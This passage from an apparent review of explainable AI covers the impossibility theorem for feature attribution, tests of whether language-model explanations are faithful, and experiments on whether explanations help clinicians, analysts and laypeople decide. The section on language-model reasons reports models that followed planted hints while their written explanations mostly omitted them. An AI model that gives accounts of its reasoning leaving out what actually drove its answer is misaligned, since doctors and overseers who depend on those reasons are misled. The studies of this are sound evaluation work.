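In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) examined what an attribution shows about a model's behaviour. Suppose a model uses only the door-motor current. It predicts a risk of 10% for one train and 4% on average, so SHAP attributes the difference of six percentage points to the current. The technician wants to know whether a slightly lower current would reduce the risk.

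In one possible model, risk rises with current around today's reading, so the answer is yes; in another, it falls, so the answer is no. Both models can predict 10% today and average 4% across the fleet, because their predictions for other readings can offset their differences around today's. The attribution is six points in both cases, so the technician can't use it to tell the models apart.

The theorem applies to attribution methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the output and its baseline average. Linear here means that if a model only adds up separate effects, each feature gets the attribution it would have had on its own. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. The theorem also requires a type of model flexible enough to behave one way near the case and quite differently elsewhere, as neural networks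 of reasonable size can. The baseline must include some readings outside the range the question is about, which is normally true.

Under these conditions, any rule for drawing a conclusion about the model from the attribution alone satisfies

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

A coin toss scores exactly 1. But sensitivity and specificity here are the rule's worst results over all the models it might be applied to, so the theorem shows that no such rule is safe for every model. It doesn't show that attributions mislead people about most models.

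Bilodeau and colleagues tested the methods in practice on neural networks, training ten on each of eight datasets, five tabular and three image. They checked whether attributions correctly indicated whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every test. LIME and plain gradients sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did better than guessing on the images.

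Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that took near-zero Shapley values to mean that certain entry criteria had no effect on the result. That conclusion doesn't follow, because a feature can have opposite effects in different ranges that cancel out in the average.

The result does not rule out every use of attributions. They do reveal how a linear model behaves, and gradients are reliable for extremely small changes. SHAP can still correctly divide the gap between a prediction and the average, which is what it was designed to do. The theorem as stated does not cover models made of decision trees, because their outputs change in steps, and the experiments didn't include any. But the two motor models in the example could easily be trees, so using trees does not avoid the problem.

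### What the defenders can answer

For models built from decision trees, software can calculate Shapley values exactly, as BMW's developers did, instead of sampling combinations of features. This answers the objection that sampling makes explanations vary, but different explanation methods can still disagree. Krishna and colleagues used all 128 combinations of the seven COMPAS features, and the exact Shapley values still conflicted with other explanations. Developers must also still choose how to fill in missing readings, and the impossibility result applies to exact values too.

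*Local Additive Feature Attribution* has a good answer to the objection about baselines. It argues that attributions computed against different baselines answer different questions, so dependence on the baseline is a failure only if developers don't state which one they used, or if they present the result as the only correct attribution. On the maintenance desk, "+18 compared with a motor drawing no current" and "−6 compared with the fleet average" are both true, but only the second is useful. The same answer works for the choice between marginal and conditional attributions, as long as the screen makes the difference clear to someone who doesn't know either term.

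Stability tests check whether features swap credit when a model is retrained. Caraker and colleagues suggest training at least five models with different random seeds and checking whether the gap between two features is large compared with its variation from model to model. If it isn't, the software should report the two features as tied. They also recommend averaging attributions over 25 or more models, but the average may not describe the one model that raised the alert. A stable explanation also isn't necessarily faithful, since the Guided BackProp maps changed little even when the network's weights were randomized.

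The best answer to the impossibility result is to ask narrower questions. If the technician wants to know whether the alert would clear if the current were one amp lower, the software can run the model with that reading and report the output. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend direct tests like this. They calculate that about 20,000 runs would be enough to check whether a 5% change in any of ten features moves the output by more than 1%, with no false positives and a sensitivity above 90%. Their guarantee assumes the output can't jump suddenly. A tree model's output does jump, but developers can read the model's thresholds and test both sides of each one.

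Changing a reading and rerunning the model correctly shows how the model responds, even when the features are correlated, though the altered reading may be unrealistic. This direct test also gives the technician much less information than a full list of reasons appears to give. Somebody has to decide in advance which questions matter, such as whether last night's repair would change the score.

None of these answers covers deliberate deception. People can make explanations that mislead, so a buyer shouldn't accept a supplier's explanations as proof that a model is fair.

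### Reasons written by language models

A language model used for decision support can explain its own answers in sentences that a doctor can read without knowing what an attribution is. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) calls such an explanation faithful if it often cites the facts that strongly affected the answer and rarely cites facts that had little effect.

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested three commercial models, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 100 medical exam questions. Each model had to quote the passage in the question that supported each step of its reasoning. The researchers then blacked out these passages one at a time and asked the question again. The answer changed in only about 10% of cases.

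The other 90% of the stated reasons may still have been true, because an exam question often contains several signs of the same disease, and a model that used all of them could reach the same answer without one. Afolabi and colleagues accept that removing one passage at a time gives only a lower bound on how much the stated reasons matter.

Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, ran a similar test with six mostly smaller models and 150 questions. Removing a medical concept that the model had cited changed its answer 23.3% of the time. But rewording the question without changing its medical content also changed the answer about 22% of the time, on a simple average across the six models. Much of the effect of removing a concept could therefore come from the ordinary instability of the answers. Instability could also explain why removing a cited concept changed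 correct answers less often (21%) than wrong ones (40%). They suspect that models reach correct answers by shortcuts, but wrong answers may be closer to guesses, which any change to the question could alter.

*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that existing faithfulness tests don't suit explanations of this kind. Asking a model for an explanation can change its answer, and answers also vary from run to run, so a single run is weak evidence.

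A second experiment by Afolabi and colleagues is more convincing because the researchers supplied the influence they were looking for. Each question included a hint stating that a particular wrong option was correct. The models chose that option in 74% to 85% of cases, and accuracy fell by at least 65 percentage points. Claude mentioned the hint in about half of its explanations, while the other two models almost never did. The researchers' automated search may have missed some subtle mentions, but probably not enough to change the result.

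*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) disputes what such tests show. It argues that written reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint, because the written steps may have contributed to the answer even if the hint did too. Planted hints are also unusual, but *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning with ordinary questions as well. It was less common in models trained to reason at length before answering, but still occurred.

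An explanation that leaves out a hint the model used can mislead a doctor, even if every other step is genuine. Suppose a colleague has written "probably sepsis" in a patient's notes, and a language model reads the notes and also suggests sepsis, citing the patient's temperature and blood pressure. The doctor may count this as a second opinion when the model has largely repeated the colleague's. Running the model again without the colleague's comment would show whether the answer depends on it. The doctor can also check the cited temperature and blood pressure against the patient's chart, whatever led the model to its answer.

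## Whether operators decide better with explanations

A doctor who knows exactly which facts a language model relied on still has to decide whether its diagnosis is right, and a faithful explanation may make no difference to that decision or may make it worse. Experiments have mostly not shown that operators reject more of a model's mistakes when they can see its reasons, although supporters of explaining each output predict that they will. Explanations have helped in some conditions, and researchers now have a reasonable idea of which ones.

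### What a fair test needs

A fair test of explanations uses people who do the job and cases like the ones they handle at work. It compares operators who see a prediction and an explanation with operators who see only the prediction. Many experiments compare explained advice with no advice, so they can't separate the effect of the explanation from that of the prediction. A fair test must also include some wrong predictions, because otherwise it can't detect overreliance. The researchers have to count correct decisions as well. BMW's developers asked assessors how much they trusted the model, but an explanation does harm if it makes people trust wrong outputs.

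Explanations can increase the number of correct decisions without making operators better at telling right recommendations from wrong ones. Suppose a model makes 100 recommendations, of which 80 are right. Without explanations, operators accept 70% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones. They make 56 correct decisions by accepting and 12 by rejecting, or 68 in total. If explanations make them more compliant and both acceptance rates rise by ten percentage points, the total becomes 64 + 10 = 74. The total rises only because the model is usually right, and operators accept two more wrong recommendations than before.

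If *a* is the share of outputs that are right, then

change in accuracy = *a* × (gain when the model is right) − (1 − *a*) × (loss when the model is wrong)

When *a* is 80%, the extra compliance raises decision accuracy by six points. Only 14% of the alerts that the maintenance desk's technicians judge are right, so the same change in behaviour would lower their accuracy by 7.2 points. Researchers therefore need to report results separately for right and wrong outputs, and a railway should be wary of an experiment in which the model was right far more often than the railway's own alerts are.

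### Experiments before 2025

The experiments that shaped this debate are several years old, and most tested attributions, heat maps or readable models rather than explanations written by language models.

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) asked 3,800 people recruited online to estimate the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. Some saw how the model calculated its estimate, and others saw only the estimate from the same model. People who saw a simple model's workings were better at predicting its estimates, but they did not follow them more closely. When the model made a large mistake on an unusual apartment, those who could see its workings were less likely to correct it. The researchers suspected information overload. The result runs against the expectation, held by supporters of readable models, that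 people catch more errors when they can follow the calculation. But the participants were not estate agents, and few of them would have known what the apartment was worth.

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal, Wu and colleagues chose tasks on which people and the model were about equally accurate, so that each had something to contribute. Participants judged whether reviews were positive and answered questions from a law school admission test. Working with the model improved their results, but adding explanations did not improve them further. Explanations made people more likely to accept the model's answer whether it was right or wrong.

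Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested clinicians in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. They gave 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants written cases with chest X-rays and asked about pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease. Some clinicians had a normal model. Others had one with a deliberate bias, for example towards diagnosing pneumonia in older patients. The explanations were heat maps, which for the biased model highlighted parts of the X-ray that had nothing to do with the disease. On their own, clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. Their accuracy then changed as follows:

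| | Prediction only | Prediction and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Normal model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

With heat maps, the clinicians regained about two of the 11 points they had lost to the biased model, a gain that could be due to chance. This is stronger evidence than the experiments with members of the public, because the clinicians knew where to look for pneumonia. A heat map over the wrong part of the chest should therefore have alerted them, but it mostly didn't.

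Two studies of professional fraud analysts were closer to ordinary working conditions. One of them, *How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Belém and colleagues, 2021), used real online transactions and a model already in service. Analysts were most accurate, and slowest, when they saw only the transaction data. Adding the model's score made them faster but less accurate. Adding an explanation from SHAP, LIME or a similar method recovered some of the lost accuracy, but not all of it. This partial recovery could be read as modest support for explanations.

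In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (2022), Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues repeated the study after changing parts of the set-up that had differed from the analysts' real job. The advantage of the explanations disappeared. Fairly small changes to the design reversed the conclusion even though the job, the kind of user and the explanation methods were the same, which is a warning about every other result in this field.

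### Explanations in ordinary sentences

Since 2025, much of the research has moved to explanations written by language models. These explanations are easier to read than a chart of Shapley values, so they might have avoided the overload that Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected.

In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered hard questions in three stages. They were right 37.0% of the time on their own, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer, and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation. Their confidence rose over the three stages, although the explanation did not make them more accurate. The sample was probably small, since the test statistics imply about 27 participants. The researchers had told participants that the AI was right about 76% of the time, so anyone who copied its answers could have expected to do much better than 49%. The participants'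 main mistake was rejecting good advice, and the explanations didn't help with that.

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) compared predictions alone with predictions accompanied by several styles of written explanation. People relied on the AI more when they saw an explanation, but their accuracy hardly changed. In an exploratory analysis, participants followed right predictions more often than wrong ones, and this gap was clearest among those who saw no explanation. Much of the extra reliance in the other groups was on wrong predictions, which may explain why accuracy hardly improved.

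*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found a slightly more favourable result. It measured appropriate reliance, meaning that a person follows the AI when it is right and overrides it when it is wrong. Written explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points when the AI combined its evidence into one piece of advice, and by 3.8 points when it gave separate advice for each type of evidence. But the explanations increased people's willingness to follow the AI by similar amounts whether its advice was right or wrong, and the paper warns against concluding that they helped anyone tell right advice from wrong. The gain may have come from people more often following a model that is usually right.

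### Skin diagnosis by the public and by doctors

The largest of the recent studies shows the same pattern in more detail. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, asked 623 members of the public whether photographs showed melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or a harmless mole. Each person judged 12 images with help from a model that was right on ten and wrong on two. Everyone saw the prediction and the model's confidence. Some also saw a heat map, similar images with the same label, or an explanation written by a language model. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, from what people managed alone:

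| Shown with the prediction | Model right | Model wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The types of explanation that produced larger gains when the model was right also produced larger losses when it was wrong. The differences in the last column could be due to chance, but the drop from right to wrong predictions was significantly larger with written explanations than with the prediction alone.

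Compared with the prediction alone, a written explanation raised accuracy by 4.8 points when the model was right and lowered it by 6.5 when the model was wrong. If those effects stayed the same at other levels of model accuracy, the explanation would do more harm than good when the model was right less than about 58% of the time. For the maintenance desk's alerts, of which 14% were right, it would lower accuracy by almost five points. Technicians who knew that most alerts were false would probably be more sceptical than people looking at moles, so the true effect could be better, but it would have to be much better for the explanation to help.

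Xu and colleagues also tested 153 primary care physicians, who had to name the disease in each photograph from a much wider range. A prediction alone raised their accuracy by 25.8 points, and a prediction with a written explanation raised it by 17.7. Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, an MIT news article about the published study, says that clinicians performed best with only a prediction. The prediction alone did raise accuracy more in the preprint, but the 8.1-point difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.268).

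Wrong predictions barely reduced the physicians' accuracy, and Xu and colleagues attribute this to the physicians' expertise. Another possible explanation is that the physicians, on their own, ranked the right disease first in only 11.5% of cases, so there were few correct answers for a wrong prediction to change. Xu and colleagues also gave the same task to 320 medical students, and a larger share of the students than of the physicians were right only when the AI was right. This supports the idea that experience protects people from wrong predictions, though the photographs came without the history and examination a doctor would normally have.

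The AI was right in about 79% of cases, but physicians using it ranked the correct disease first only about a third of the time. They included it in their top three in about 60% of cases, which means that many considered the correct answer but ranked another above it.

### Marks on medical images

*Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging* (Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues, 2024) is mainly about people rejecting good advice. The researchers asked 125 people from ten countries to look for bleeding inside the skull on 50 head scans. Everyone read each scan three times, in separate sessions: once without AI, once with an AI prediction, and once with a prediction and marks on the scan. *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, 2026), a summary of the version published in *The Lancet Digital Health*, reports that 50 of the readers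 were radiologists and that the advice was right in 80% of cases.

The design meets most of the requirements for a fair test, and the result favours explanations. The marks made readers less likely to reject correct advice and improved their performance, particularly on difficult scans that showed bleeding. Rejecting correct advice did more harm overall than accepting wrong advice.

The most quoted figure from the study is the odds ratio of 1.84 that Yesil gives for diagnostic accuracy, which would take a reader who is right on 80% of scans to about 88%. This figure compares accuracy when readers had both correct advice and marks with accuracy when they had no AI, so it includes any effect of the prediction itself and leaves out the scans on which the advice was wrong. The benefit of the marks alone can be judged only from the comparison with the prediction without marks, for which Yesil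 gives no accuracy figure.

Other work on medical images is consistent with a benefit for some readers. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023) state their conclusion in their title, *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, and it again concerns correct advice. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts*, by non-task experts they meant doctors in internal and emergency medicine, and they wanted more research on avoiding blind overreliance.

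*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2023) tested explanations that pointed to the features dermatologists look for. Clinicians were more confident than with unexplained AI, but no more accurate. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025) later reported that the same approach improved accuracy.

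Readers can also raise more false alarms when software marks suspected problems for them. In *Artificial intelligence assisted reader evaluation in acute CT head interpretation* (Novak, 2026), readers used software that outlines each suspected problem on a head scan. They detected more critical abnormalities, and emergency clinicians using it became about as sensitive as radiologists without it, but specificity fell.

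### Loan decisions and stated accuracy

Most administrative decisions rely on tables of data rather than medical images. In *The Role of Explanation Styles and Perceived Accuracy on Decision Making*, Chae, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied predictive process monitoring, in which software predicts how a case in progress, such as a loan application, will end. Their 179 participants, mostly students and people recruited online, each judged four applications, two of which the model predicted correctly and two incorrectly. Half the participants read that the model was 96% accurate, and half read that the same model was 63% accurate. They decided once with the prediction alone and again after seeing a list of important features, an if-then rule or a counterfactual.

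Counterfactual explanations raised the average number of correct decisions, out of four, by 0.31. The effect was strongest among people who had read that the model was 63% accurate, whose average rose from 2.39 to 2.84. The other two explanation styles made no significant difference. Chae and colleagues think people examine explanations more critically when they expect the model to make mistakes.

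There are good reasons not to rely on this finding. No group decided twice without an explanation, so some of the improvement may come from having a second look. The strongest result, an average of 2.84 correct decisions out of four, is also impossible if the paper describes the task correctly. After the explanation, that group agreed with the model on an average of 3.48 applications. Since only two of the four predictions were right, its members must have accepted at least 1.48 wrong ones on average, so they could have averaged at most 2.52 correct decisions.

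The effect of stated accuracy is doubtful too. Before seeing any explanation, people who had read a stated accuracy of 63% made about 2.3 correct decisions out of four, and those who had read 96% made about 2.0, the score expected from tossing a coin. Most of that difference comes from one of the six groups, which scored 1.70. There is firmer evidence that participants agreed with too many predictions. Every group accepted about three of the four, regardless of the stated accuracy.

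### Pooled results

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measures effects with Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of individual scores. A value of 0.2 counts as small and 0.5 as medium.

Vaccaro and colleagues found that people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.23). Explaining the AI's output made no significant difference to either result. They suggest that researchers should pay less attention to explanations and more to whether the person or the AI is better at the task and how to divide it between them. Where people were better than the AI, the combination did better than either alone (*g* = 0.46). In one experiment, people identified birds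 correctly 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%, presumably because the people were good enough to notice when the AI was wrong.

This evidence combines results from very different tasks, so an average effect of zero could mean that some explanations helped and others did harm. The experiments with explanations may also have used harder questions or different participants than the experiments without them.

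Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, looked for such a split in the same 74 papers. They noticed that the typical experiment had one session, about 30 cases and no practice, and never told participants whether their decisions had been right. Only ten papers included any such feedback. The results below compare people and AI together with whichever was better alone:

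| | Hedges' *g* | 95% interval | Effect sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations with feedback | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 | 24 |
| Explanations without feedback | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 | 148 |

When the AI gave no explanations, feedback made no clear difference. Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations help mainly when people can learn from outcomes how reliable the AI is. This is plausible, since a technician who sees "high motor current" beside 30 alerts, and finds out each time whether the motor was worn, can learn how reliably the phrase indicates wear. However, the positive estimate rests on 24 effect sizes and its interval includes zero. None of the experiments randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not, so something else about those experiments may have caused the difference.

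In the newest meta-analysis, explanations from AI were associated with a larger advantage for people with AI over people working alone (*p* = 0.002), unlike in the 2024 meta-analysis. For this newer study, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), AI agents searched for, read and analysed 420 papers on generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. As in 2024, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (*g* = −0.35).

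That association is weaker support than it looks, because the comparison is with people who had no AI. An explanation that merely persuaded people to follow a model better than themselves would produce the same result. The paper also reports larger gains when the AI was better at the task than the people were. It describes its analysis of such factors as exploratory and unable to establish causes. Its human checks covered samples of only 30 papers at each stage. Still, a real change since 2023 is possible, because a language model's written explanation can contain facts about the case that the reader didn't know, which a SHAP chart seldom does.

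### When checking is cheaper than starting again

The mixed results make more sense if operators decide whether to check an AI's advice by weighing the effort against what they stand to gain. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) argued that people do this in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. They tested the idea in five studies with 731 participants, who had to find the way out of a maze with the help of a simulated AI.

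Explanations reduced overreliance in hard mazes, where tracing a route already drawn is much quicker than finding one, and a route that goes through a wall is obviously wrong. In an easy maze, following an explanation step by step takes about as much effort as solving the maze, so people who want to save effort do neither. Overreliance also depended on how easy the explanation was to follow and how much money was at stake.

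Fok and Weld (2023) argued in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation can help people do better than the AI only if it lets them verify the answer, and that most explanations don't. A drawn route lets people check the answer, whereas a list of influential features only shows what the model used. In the apartment experiment, people could see exactly how the model had calculated a price from floor area and bathrooms and still have no way to tell whether the price was correct.

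The account fits the medical results fairly well. A radiologist can look at a marked patch of a scan and decide in seconds whether it shows blood, which is much faster than searching the scan again. That would explain why marks helped readers accept correct advice on difficult scans with bleeding. A layperson who reads that a mole has an irregular border can't judge what that means, because few moles are perfectly regular and a layperson doesn't know how much irregularity is too much. The text therefore makes them more confident in the advice without helping them check it.

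It fits the heat maps in Jabbour and colleagues' study less well. Clinicians could see with little effort that the highlighted area was irrelevant, but that shows only that the model's reasoning is bad. They still have to read the whole X-ray to find out whether the patient has pneumonia.

On the maintenance desk, the best explanations would suggest a quick test. Suppose a full inspection takes an hour. If the explanation is "Tank pressure has been falling since 4 a.m.", the technician can fit a gauge and know in five minutes whether air is leaking. "Temperature contributed 0.13" suggests no such test, so the technician still has to do the full inspection. When a failure triggers no alert, the technician has no explanation to check. Similarly, a reader who doubts that a scan is clear must search all of it.

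### Deciding before seeing the output

If people skip checking the AI's answer because it takes effort, software can make skipping harder. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three ways of doing this with 199 participants, who were choosing ingredients to change in meals. One design made participants give their own answer before seeing the AI's, another made them wait for the AI's answer, and the third showed it only if they asked. Taken together, the three designs reduced overreliance compared with just showing an explanation, but did not eliminate it. Participants disliked the designs that worked best, and the benefit went mainly to those who enjoy effortful thinking.

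More recent evidence is less encouraging. Xu and colleagues had half their participants diagnose each image before seeing the AI's advice and half afterwards. Final accuracy did not differ significantly between the two groups, either for the public (*p* = 0.650) or for physicians (*p* = 0.572). People who saw the advice first were somewhat more likely to be right on the images the AI got right and wrong on the others. Among physicians given written explanations, the share who followed the AI this way was 19 percentage points higher when the advice came first, but with about 19 physicians in each group, that is a difference of roughly four people.

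Xu and colleagues recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before seeing the model's advice, and Zewe reports the same recommendation. This is a reasonable precaution against being led by the model, and it leaves a record of what the clinician thought independently. But Xu and colleagues' experiment doesn't show that it leads to more correct diagnoses. The comparison was also a little unusual, because participants who saw the advice first had to make their final decision after it had disappeared from the screen.

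Deciding before seeing the model's output suits jobs in which every case reaches the operator anyway, such as BMW's goodwill requests or a radiologist's scans. It makes little sense for alerts, because the desk's model selects which of 200 trains need attention, and technicians can't assess all 200 each morning before looking at the list. They could still decide what they expect to find on a train with an alert before opening the explanation, but that judgement wouldn't be independent because they would already know about the alert.

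### Time and workload

Explanations rarely save time. In the brain-scan study, correct advice with marks shortened reading by an average of 1.81 seconds compared with no AI, a difference that could be due to chance. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, people were slowest with the most persuasive style and no more accurate. The fraud analysts were faster but less accurate when they had a model's score.

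For the maintenance desk, the reading time itself would be affordable. If technicians spend two minutes on the reasons for each of 575 alerts, they use about 19 hours over 50 days, the time needed for 19 inspections. What matters far more is which alerts they then reject. Catching a failure saves ten times the cost of an inspection, so wrongly rejecting a correct alert loses nine inspections' worth of money even after allowing for the inspection saved. The table counts everything in inspections and compares the results with inspecting every train that has an alert:

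| False alerts rejected | Correct alerts rejected | Saved | Lost | Reading | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 100 | 45 | 19 | +36 |
| 100 | 10 | 100 | 90 | 19 | −9 |

A difference of five trains determines whether the explanation is worthwhile. In both rows, the technicians make more correct decisions than before because they reject far more false alerts than correct ones, so both would look like successes in an experiment that reported only accuracy.

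Reading explanations is harder to justify when an operator has less time. A nurse with 30 patients may read the first few explanations of a shift and ignore the rest. Experiments that pay people to look at 12 or 50 cases in a quiet room can't show how long operators would keep reading explanations at work.

### From experiments to daily work

Daily work differs from these experiments in ways that could change the results in either direction. Operators see thousands of cases and often learn what happened, which should help them if Berger and colleagues are right about feedback. They also know things that an experiment leaves out, as Allegheny County's hotline workers did when they overruled wrong scores without any explanation. But they are tired and interrupted, and somebody may hold them responsible for ignoring the model. The share of wrong outputs also differs, from about a fifth of cases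 in both the skin and brain-scan studies to six in seven of the maintenance desk's alerts.

Field trials that isolate explanations are scarce, although the design is simple. Software can show reasons beside a random half of the alerts and record which alerts operators reject. After 50 days, the maintenance desk would have about 248 false alerts and 40 correct ones in each half. If technicians reject around 30% of false alerts, the desk could measure the effect of the reasons on that rate to within about eight percentage points. For correct alerts, with a rejection rate of around 10%, the margin would be about 13 points, too wide to distinguish five lost failures from ten. A year's alerts would reduce it to about five points. Technicians might also apply what they learn from the explained alerts to the others, which would hide part of the benefit. Assigning whole depots at random would reduce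 this problem, if the railway has enough of them.

Hospitals have at least tested predictions in this kind of setting. EMJ's *Does AI Improve Diagnostic Accuracy of Intracranial Haemorrhage?* reports a study of 9,954 head scans at one medical centre in 2021. AI assistance did not significantly improve radiologists' accuracy or reporting time. Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues found clear gains from correct advice on the same task. But their experiment used different software and mostly readers who were not radiologists, and the hospital's radiologists may already have been so accurate that there was little to improve. A hospital that expects marks on a scan to improve diagnosis because of that experiment should therefore measure the result on its own wards.

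## What people without machine-learning training take from explanations

Explanations rarely improve decisions, perhaps partly because operators misread them. A SHAP chart describes how a model reached its output, but nurses and technicians usually want to know about the patient or the train, and may read the chart as if it described them. People can find a chart clear and helpful even when they misread it, so their opinion of an explanation is weak evidence of what they learned from it.

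### Liking, feeling and knowing

Some studies ask people whether they like an explanation or feel they understand it, while others test whether people can use it to predict or correct the model. A test needs questions with right answers, such as whether an alert would clear if the motor current were two amps lower. *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Explanations?* (2025), on systems that make recommendations to groups, used six questions to test understanding. Participants also rated their own understanding before and after the test. The analysis used the later rating, which is probably more realistic because participants had just worked through the questions.

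It is hard to test whether people understand a model's explanations. In *Conversational Explanations* (2025), participants saw three image classifiers that gave the same answers on five example images but had different explanations, and had to say which would be most accurate on new images. The researchers had selected images on which the more accurate classifiers had more reasonable explanations, so a participant could choose correctly by assuming that a reasonable explanation means an accurate model, which would be a risky assumption at work.

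### Heart specialists who liked SHAP

In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026) interviewed 12 cardiologists, two heart failure nurses and an internist in Germany and showed them a prototype that uses seven blood values to warn that a patient's heart failure is about to get worse. Each person saw one prediction explained by a SHAP bar chart, a table of counterfactuals and a short rule based on two blood values. Twelve of the 15 ranked the SHAP chart first, and 14 said it helped them understand the prediction.

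However, seven of them were unsure at some point what the chart meant. "I don't know what a SHAP value is," one cardiologist said. The interviewers had briefly introduced each explanation beforehand, and they cleared up the confusion about labels and units with a few more words.

Haas and colleagues didn't ask anyone to predict what the model would do with different blood values, so the interviews show how much specialists liked the chart but not how well they understood it. They may have liked it partly because it matched their own clinical judgement, as ten participants said it did. One said they would have guessed that the most important factor was NT-proBNP, a substance in the blood that rises when the heart is under strain.

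In the interviews, six participants at first misread the table of counterfactuals. Each of its three rows was a separate example of altered blood values that would change the prediction, but the participants took the rows for measurements of the same patient over time. This mistake is serious because a doctor who made it on a ward might think the patient was already recovering.

### Child-welfare screeners

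For *Sibyl* (2021), Zytek, Liu and colleagues worked for a year with 19 social workers and supervisors in a Colorado county who decide which reports of child abuse to investigate. A regression model with 461 inputs gives these staff a risk score from 1 to 20, based on the likelihood that the child will be removed from home within two years. The researchers built a tool that uses SHAP to list how much each input contributed to the score, and 13 screeners tried it on artificial data.

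The screeners called the list helpful in 91.8% of their 73 case analyses. They said the same of a tool for trying out different inputs in only 16.4% of the analyses, and never said it of a ranking of the inputs that mattered most to the model overall.

Twelve data and social scientists with no experience of child-welfare screening also used the tool. They found the list helpful almost as often, in 90.7% of analyses, but said they had relied heavily on the model in 46.4% of cases, compared with 15.6% for the screeners. One wrote that they had no idea what was going on in a case and had deferred completely to the model. Ratings of helpfulness therefore did not distinguish people who weighed the model's reasons from people who just followed its recommendations.

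Zytek and colleagues did not test whether screeners understood the list correctly. They also could not measure whether it improved decisions, because the artificial cases had no real outcomes.

### What people get wrong in tests

Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, tested 200 adults in Britain, 79% of whom had little or no knowledge of machine learning. The participants saw explanations of models, a regression and a decision tree, that estimated the risk of a disease from seven health measurements. Both models were simple enough to explain exactly, so unfaithful explanations could not have caused the participants' mistakes.

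For each explanation, participants judged one statement that the explanation settled and one that it left open. They could answer "true", "false" or "cannot infer". The table gives the share of correct answers. For the open statements, the paper's text gives only the figure for counterfactuals, 39%. The other three are estimates from its regression results.

| Explanation | Statement it settled | Statement it left open |
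|---|---|---|
| Chart of each measurement's importance | 68% | About 20% |
| Chart of predictions as two measurements change | 85% | About 24% |
| Counterfactual | 53% | 39% |
| The model itself | 50% | About 27% |

One statement that participants judged from the importance chart was that a higher body mass index and more insulin would raise the predicted risk of diabetes. The correct answer was "cannot infer", because the chart showed how much each measurement mattered but not whether it raised or lowered the risk. Only about a fifth of participants answered correctly on this chart, fewer than would be expected from random guessing among the three answers. Those who got it wrong were more confident than those who got it right.

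Some participants may have answered from general knowledge, since a high body mass index does make diabetes more likely. Others may have avoided "cannot infer" because they expected every question to have an answer. These are weaknesses in the test, but operators have the same habits at work. A nurse who knows that obesity raises the risk of diabetes may assume that the model has learned this too.

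The last row is a problem for supporters of readable models. Participants who saw the actual tree or equation were right only half the time about a statement they could have checked against it. They were members of the public, and operators who used the same model every day would probably do better. But a model that specialists can read may still need explaining to the people who use it.

In *Critical Empirical Study on Black-box Explanations in AI*, John-Mathews (2021) found a gap between how much people felt they could do with an explanation and how much they actually could. He asked 400 French adults to imagine that a bank's model had refused them a 26-month loan of €1,500. A quarter received no explanation, and the others saw a points table, Shapley values or two counterfactuals.

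| | No explanation | Points table | Shapley values | Counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Felt able to change the result (1 to 7) | 3.97 | 4.84 | 4.46 | 4.86 |
| Right answers on how to change it (out of 2) | 0.49 | 1.36 | 0.55 | 1.05 |
| Right answers on what counted for or against them (out of 2) | 1.06 | 1.36 | 1.52 | 1.16 |
| Right answers on how other facts would affect the result (out of 2) | 0.78 | 1.22 | 0.80 | 0.56 |

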